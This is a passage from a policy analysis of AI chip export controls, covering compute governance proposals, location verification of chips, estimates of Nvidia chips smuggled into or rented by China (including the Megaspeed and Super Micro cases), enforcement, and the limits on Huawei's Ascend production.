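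The middle column is idealised, because a follower benefits from better methods only if it learns or reinvents them, and leading companies now publish less about theirs. Newer chips would lower the counts in both columns, but the two columns would still move in opposite directions as long as methods improve and larger runs keep producing better models.

### The case for guarding compute anyway

Advocates of compute controls accept most of these differences but argue that chips are still by far the easiest to guard of everything a developer needs. Data and algorithms are information, and officials have a poor record of containing it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

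A large cluster is hard to hide. The 16,000 chips in the example would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling, based on the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's eight-chip servers. They also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. That leaves few places to check, although some installations might be underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding one does not reveal which models it trains. Whoever holds the chips can also cut off a user immediately, and two users cannot use the same computing time.

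The strongest argument that computing power can be guarded like enriched uranium is that advanced chipmaking depends on fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting states, controls goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Commercial uranium enrichment is also concentrated, with four companies doing nearly all of it, but a determined state can assemble a small enrichment plant from parts that many firms sell, as Khan's customers tried to do.

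Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions that rely on this concentration. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training and, in time, inspect the largest data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Access to chips would give states a reason to join. A basic registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. After that, random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run would require diverting a great many chips.

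Belfield, who also co-wrote the paper with Sastry, answers three common objections. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger, and Belfield replies that tests of each new model will supply the evidence. The second is that the IAEA has failed, and Belfield replies that most assessments judge it a success. The third is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield grants that a finished model may be intangible, but says that the equipment and electricity used to train it are not. This is a good defence of controls on training, but it does not solve the problem that finished models can be copied.

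The proposals would also take time. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Belfield expects China to stay outside an AI agency at first, so inspections would not initially cover the country that the chip rules target.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set number of operations. The paper acknowledges that better methods would soon make any fixed limit obsolete, and suggests that experts revise it regularly. Lowering the limit would account for better methods but make inspection much harder. In the example above, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16,000 chips would be looking for clusters of 600 three years later.

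### The newest frontier and last year's

Much of the disagreement disappears once the table's two columns are considered separately. The concentration of suppliers and the visibility of large clusters matter most for a new frontier run. A follower limited to 5,300 chips could match the leader's first model a year late, but by then the leader would be training on 64,000. As long as larger runs produce more capable models, chip controls can help preserve a gap between the leader and the follower.

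Controls on compute cannot keep any particular capability out of reach for long. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such controls may influence when a capability becomes available rather than whether it does. Chatham House rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, partly because developers adapt their algorithms. The table supports that view for last year's capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a chip shortage can keep a follower a year behind the newest models.

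A stockpile of old chips becomes more useful over time for reaching a fixed level of capability. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months, which is true for a company competing at the frontier. But an old H100 still performs as many operations as it did when new, and better methods get more out of each one. With efficiency tripling every year, a stock of H100s from 2023 could do 27 times as much in 2026 towards reaching a 2023 level of capability.

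Which measure of delay matters depends on what a government fears. If it fears a rival's military or economic strength, the gap at the frontier may be worth preserving even as older capabilities spread. For a government worried that criminals will use a model to break into hospital networks, the relevant date is when a model that good becomes cheap or free to download, and a lead at the frontier is useful mainly because it gives time to repair the networks.

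Even frontier training could become harder to guard if developers learned to split a training run across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, is a hundred times as large, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the leading models.

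### Checking where a chip is

Officials cannot guard chips without knowing where they are. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that BIS could not reliably tell where chips end up after export. This matters for Belfield's case, which relied on the 2024 view that diversion was small. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

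The most promising remedy is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 3 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 450 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The owner could still cheat by extracting the key and answering from another machine in Singapore, so the key has to be in a protected part of the chip.

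*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that software-only location verification is feasible and relatively cheap. It estimates that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed signals with alternatives such as video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only timed signals and physical inspections met all the criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In simulations of more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling rates, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers still expect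 timed signals mainly to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, and they consider it impossible to know how much smuggling the method would deter.

A smuggler can also disconnect a chip. The missing signal would be suspicious, but would not show where the chip had gone. Even when a chip's location is known, it does not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would correctly show Singapore in both cases, so catching the second requires checks on the data centre's customers.

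### What is ready in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. BIS could use the results in audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, and cites CSET's estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, a check could show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than mainland China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

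The pending Chip Security Act would require some form of check. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, though its announcement of 30 November makes it more plausible.

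The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a mechanism and let it choose from several. On-site audits are one option, but the text calls for them to be "periodic" rather than random. With enough warning, an owner could bring chips back for the audit or move incriminating equipment elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors use random and short-notice visits for this reason.

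A chip's location does not show how much training it has done. To enforce a limit on training, an inspector would need a meter inside the chip that counts its operations, or a cryptographic record of the training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Inspectors could already visit data centres and measure their power use. Software has identified AI training from a cluster's activity with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to fool it.

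On-chip meters still need between 18 months and four years of development, and then about four more years to spread through the world's data centres. They don't have to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialised laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find traces of it. The schedule is a bigger problem. If work had begun in April 2026, when the survey appeared, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. If training efficiency tripled every year until the earlier date, a training run that took 16,000 H100s in 2026 would then need about 40.

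## Counting the restricted chips that Chinese developers still use

Chinese developers get American AI chips by importing them under licence, buying smuggled ones, or renting chips in data centres abroad. No official record covers all three routes, so analysts estimate each from different evidence. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

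Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would perform as many 8-bit operations a second. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.3. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this measure leaves out memory and software, which also determine how useful a chip is.

### Licensed imports

The evidence on the H20 is fairly good. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. That is roughly 1.5 million chips, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

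Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since President Trump allowed their sale in December 2025. The main source of error in this count is mistaking orders or licences for deliveries. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, so counting those orders as imports would overstate the number that arrived about fiftyfold.

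### Smuggled chips

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from cases of diverted chips and from the Chinese resale market.

For the first estimate, it listed chips that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing by the end of 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The table groups these entries and adds the legal status of each case as of early December 2026.

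| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Three people charged |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | No public charges; company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Nine smaller cases | about 17,000 | about 20,000 | Mixed |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power on the list, and no court has ruled on either. The only entry that Epoch AI attributes to a plea deal concerns 1,776 chips.

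Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation takes the middle of the range for each large case, which leaves 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other cases add about 30,000. If 80% of the reporting is accurate and investigators have detected a quarter of all diversion, the result is:

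(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain number and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from the detection rate. With the other numbers unchanged, a rate of 80% gives about 190,000 in the simplified calculation, and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and of corporate fraud, where they detect about a third.

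The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. Typical values within those ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, give 117,000 chips. Since some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the figure to about 143,000. For both years together, its full model gives a median estimate equivalent to 700,000 H100s, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

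Epoch AI combined the two results into a final estimate of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which makes extreme values rarer even without new evidence.

The next table compares this with earlier work. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose researchers made the first detailed estimate for 2024. All figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

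| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumed that more of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models.

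Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also put the 2024 flow at one-tenth to one-half of China's capacity for training AI models, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*.

Online advertisements provide a rougher check. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same servers, and the figure estimates the stock at one point in time rather than a year's imports.

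### What customs records add

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on prosecutors or sellers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, dates the figures to April 2024 through June 2025 and adds that the imported servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. Stewart also says that the gap does not prove diversion.

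Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Two countries often record the same goods differently, especially when a shipment passes through a third port. The recorded prices are also consistent with servers built on the H20, which was legal in China for most of the period. Epoch AI's import figures put an H20 at about $12,000, so the chips in an eight-chip server would cost nearly $100,000, which is within the recorded price band. The $3.2 billion is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the smuggling through Malaysia that this gap could reflect.

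Exports to Malaysia are also hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the equipment on, and it could be doing both.

Searching for individual shipments gives much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works with trade records, identified 50 diverted shipments together worth about $13.4 million. It used six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents, so it believes the true volume is almost certainly higher.

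These sources may count some of the same chips, so their figures cannot simply be added together. Prosecutors allege that some of the Super Micro servers travelled through Malaysia, so the same machines may appear in both the indictment and the trade gap. They may also appear in the resale market. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion of restricted chips on sale in China between April and July 2025, and many of the servers on sale were Super Micro products. To avoid double counting, Epoch AI blended its diversion and resale estimates instead of summing them.

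### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that became an Nvidia cloud partner days after changing owners in 2023, is relevant to both the smuggling and the rental estimates. According to press reports that Grunewald collects, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

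Renting out the chips was generally legal at the time, as long as Megaspeed was not a Chinese company. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China itself. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

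Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found at those warehouses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 50,000 chips were in storage all along. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allowed for anywhere from none to all of the missing chips having reached China. If Nvidia is right, none did, and the list of alleged diversions shrinks by almost 40%. The estimate of China's total supply of compute might change much less, because Megaspeed could have rented the same chips to Chinese customers from Malaysia, though any chips that sat in a warehouse would have added nothing to that supply.

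Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. Most public information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials.

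Members of the House of Representatives questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators asked about smuggling, sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

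Huang's testimony established that smuggling happens but did little to show how much. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes the answers as evasive. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told Nvidia.

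### Super Micro, Aperia, Moonshot and newer allegations

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The charges remain allegations, and the indictment does not name the company, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, all in April and May 2025, although they allege that most of the rest went there too.

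The servers' power needs support the prosecutors' account. A company in Bangkok reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A little-known company is unlikely to have had that much capacity for its own use.

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

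The evidence about Moonshot AI comes from financing documents filed in China. According to Grunewald's summary, a subsidiary of an online liquor seller sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, and Moonshot now rents those servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the servers are both smuggled and rented, and an analyst who added up smuggling cases and rental contracts would count them twice.

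Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, before several further allegations. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reports an arrest in October over shipments through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges are unproven. Two people who know Alice Huang say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Their account is second-hand, and some of those chips may be the ones Megaspeed bought.

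*Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes reporting that links companies associated with Alice Huang to smuggled chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*. Finds like these confirm a smuggling route but don't show how many servers took it.

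### Chips rented abroad

Rented compute is the hardest part to estimate, because rentals do not appear in Chinese customs records and cloud providers do not publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that American cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. If Chinese companies rented 1% of that capacity, they would have the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, four times the estimated deliveries of H200s under licence.

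Analysts have to work from press reports, purchases by companies like Megaspeed, and occasional accounts of individual projects. In March 2025, for example, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on rented servers there and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking the story. Analysts can learn from an account like this that the practice exists, but not much about how often it happens or how many chips it involves.

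Epoch AI's numbers give an idea of the scale behind Grunewald's "almost half". They imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling added about 660,000. For smuggled and rented chips to make up exactly half of the total, Chinese companies would have to rent another 540,000:

(660,000 + 540,000) ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000 + 540,000) = 50%

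Grunewald wrote in November 2026, so this is only a check on the order of magnitude. The share also depends on the smuggling estimate. With the same 540,000 rented chips, it is 41% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 64% at the high end.

Traces left in finished models may eventually help with counting restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such signs are evidence that a developer used the chips, but not of how it got them. It could have bought them from smugglers or rented them abroad.

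### What leakage costs the buyer

Chinese buyers do not appear able to get as many chips, as soon and at the same price, as they would without export controls. If they could, the controls would have no effect.

Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, according to Epoch AI. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by two of Epoch AI's cases, a billion dollars buys 40,000 chips legally but only 20,000 to 27,000 at those resale prices. The markup is also evidence of a shortage, since few companies would pay it if they could buy enough comparable chips legally. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the American government lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025.

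Some China experts in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) similarly argue that large smuggling operations would be unnecessary if China had comparable technology. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Feith supports the controls, and the companies have reasons to complain about them, but high prices and continued smuggling also suggest that access is limited.

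Small deliveries are also hard to combine into a large training cluster. Sellers told reporters in 2024 about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. A developer who needed 16,000 H100s would have to place between 53 and 80 orders of 200 to 300 chips. The chips might arrive months apart, in servers from different makers, and faster chips in a shared training run often have to wait for slower ones. Shipments also pass through several countries and front companies, which makes it hard to plan around a delivery date.

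This obstacle is smaller for the biggest alleged schemes. According to prosecutors, the Super Micro defendants shipped complete servers in bulk and began sending B200s once they were available. If that is true, their customers may have received current chips with little delay. Their main disadvantages would then have been the higher price and the risk that supplies would stop. Companies that rent chips abroad run a similar risk, because the provider or a new rule can end their access halfway through a project.

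Epoch AI's central estimate is that the restricted chips getting through to China amount to only about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly what the American company xAI alone had at the end of 2025. But they add about 55% to the compute China had from legal imports and domestic production, with a range of 24% to 133%. An assessor should therefore subtract smuggled and rented chips from the shortage before converting it into months of delay. Because the number of these chips is uncertain, the estimate of delay is uncertain too.

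### Whether the rules are enforced

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes BIS as running on a fraction of the money involved in the trade it polices. Its staff have struggled to keep pace. The Commerce Department started looking at Megaspeed in 2024, yet the company was still importing chips in 2025. In the Super Micro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. A two-year investigation may lead to the smugglers' punishment, but the chips will have been running in China for much of that time.

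BIS has relied heavily on sellers to check their own customers. Nvidia carried out the Megaspeed audit itself, and both Megaspeed and Aperia had been official Nvidia partners. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. In most of these cases, according to Grunewald, an obscure company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need and received them anyway. A seller that turns down such an order loses the revenue, and the buyer may get the same chips from another supplier.

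Huang has said that Nvidia insists on compliance by its partners, and he urged Super Micro to improve its controls. McGuire argues that the case shows at least a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia, as well as the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. The evidence supports this broader criticism even if investigators clear Nvidia of knowing about any diversion.

Penalties have grown. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in fines and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. That is about a sixth of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case alone. A markup of 50% to 100% on those servers would bring in an extra $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, so fines on this scale may not outweigh the profits. Prosecutors charged six men within three weeks in the spring of 2026, by CyberScoop's count. Prison is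 a stronger deterrent than fines for people whom American police can reach, but selling these chips is legal inside China.

Other governments have begun to help. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. Together the two shipments were worth about 25 million US dollars, less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found in the trade records.

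The November 2026 rule should make it harder to set up another company like Megaspeed, because officials can now examine a Singaporean buyer's owners, finances and customers before it receives any advanced chips. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters and data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership, and it threatens trade restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Morrison Foerster points out that the restriction on rentals also applies to later holders of the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

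Licence applications could also give officials their first systematic data on how much compute Chinese companies rent. That depends on data centres reporting honestly and on BIS having enough staff to check what they report. The new requirements also add to BIS's work. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips, some will probably try to replace them with smuggled ones, just as the H20 ban of April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle. The fall in rentals would then overstate how much compute the rule had taken away.

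## Estimating what China can make itself and how large the shortage is

A chip made in China needs no American licence, so export controls can limit domestic production only by restricting access to the machines, parts and foreign factories it depends on. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip companies produce. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture its Ascend chips.

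An AI chip is usually a package of several parts. One or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with very fine wiring. The scarcest of these parts limits how many packages Huawei can finish.

### From lithography to packaging

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*,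 published by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that engineers in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from old ASML parts. Epoch AI doubts that such efforts will succeed before 2030.

Defects then ruin many of the dies. If they fall at random, the share of dies without one (the yield) is

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 35% for the dies in Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and about 18% for those in its predecessor, the 910C. The dies are roughly 400 and 665 square millimetres respectively, and each chip has two. Ignoring waste at the edges, one standard wafer would produce enough working dies for about 31 Ascend 950s or nine 910Cs. The 950 is the weaker chip, but at this defect rate a wafer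 of 950s would provide about twice as much computing power. SMIC's actual defect rate is not public. A commentary from the Asia Society cites estimates that its yields on 5-nanometre-class chips are about a third of TSMC's, and its costs 40% to 50% higher.

Memory is currently a tighter limit than logic. Making HBM involves thinning memory dies, stacking them and connecting them vertically, and the three companies that do this in volume are all outside China. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues already called HBM the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025). Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the American restrictions of December 2024. At eight stacks per 910C, that is enough for about 1.6 million chips if none fail. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

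CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would be the main domestic source of replacement HBM. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. These year-end figures overstate annual production, because capacity is lower earlier in the year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. After accounting for both, Epoch AI cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four, to enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 Ascend chips.

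Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own version without naming a source. CXMT started mass production of a new memory generation in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But the chips it unveiled were a low-power type with much less bandwidth than HBM.

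China is relatively strong in packaging, because Chinese companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import many of the tools. But a failed 910C package wastes two working logic dies and eight memory stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails. Huawei's plans depend on larger packages, which are harder to assemble.

### Why counting Ascends misleads

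Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table converts its estimate for each chip type into H100-equivalents. PR and DT are two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies but different memory.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably low-power memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
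| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

By the same estimate, Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips that year, four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's average chip has the computing power of almost four H100s, so its total is 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, and the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%.

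Huawei also may not be able to repeat all of this output. Chips with foreign HBM account for 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the stockpile used for most of them is nearly gone. Half of all the units have no HBM. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half as fast as the 910C, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but slow for generating the answer.

H100-equivalents may still overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they measure theoretical peak speed. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 79% its peak speed implies. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

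Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support almost a million H100-equivalents a year from Huawei by 2028, still only about 1% of Nvidia's output. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times by then, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times. More memory alone would then help Huawei less than it does now.

### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei without knowing it

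American rules have kept Huawei from ordering its AI chips at TSMC since 2020, so other companies ordered them on its behalf. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company. McGuire puts the number of Ascend dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 at nearly three million. With two dies per 910C and one failed package in five, three million dies would give:

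3,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.8 × 0.79 ≈ 950,000 H100-equivalents

That is slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026, but it is an upper limit because some of the dies went into the older and weaker 910B.

Analysts disagree about how much SMIC contributed in those years. The research firm SemiAnalysis, writing about the 910B, said the wafers obtained through Sophgo and similar companies were fairly few compared with SMIC's own production. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made almost all the 910B and 910C dies. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic and South Korean memory. Past Ascend sales are therefore a poor guide to what SMIC can make. BIS's January 2025 rule for chip factories was meant to end orders like Sophgo's, and if it works, the dies from TSMC were a one-time supply.

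### A balance for 2026

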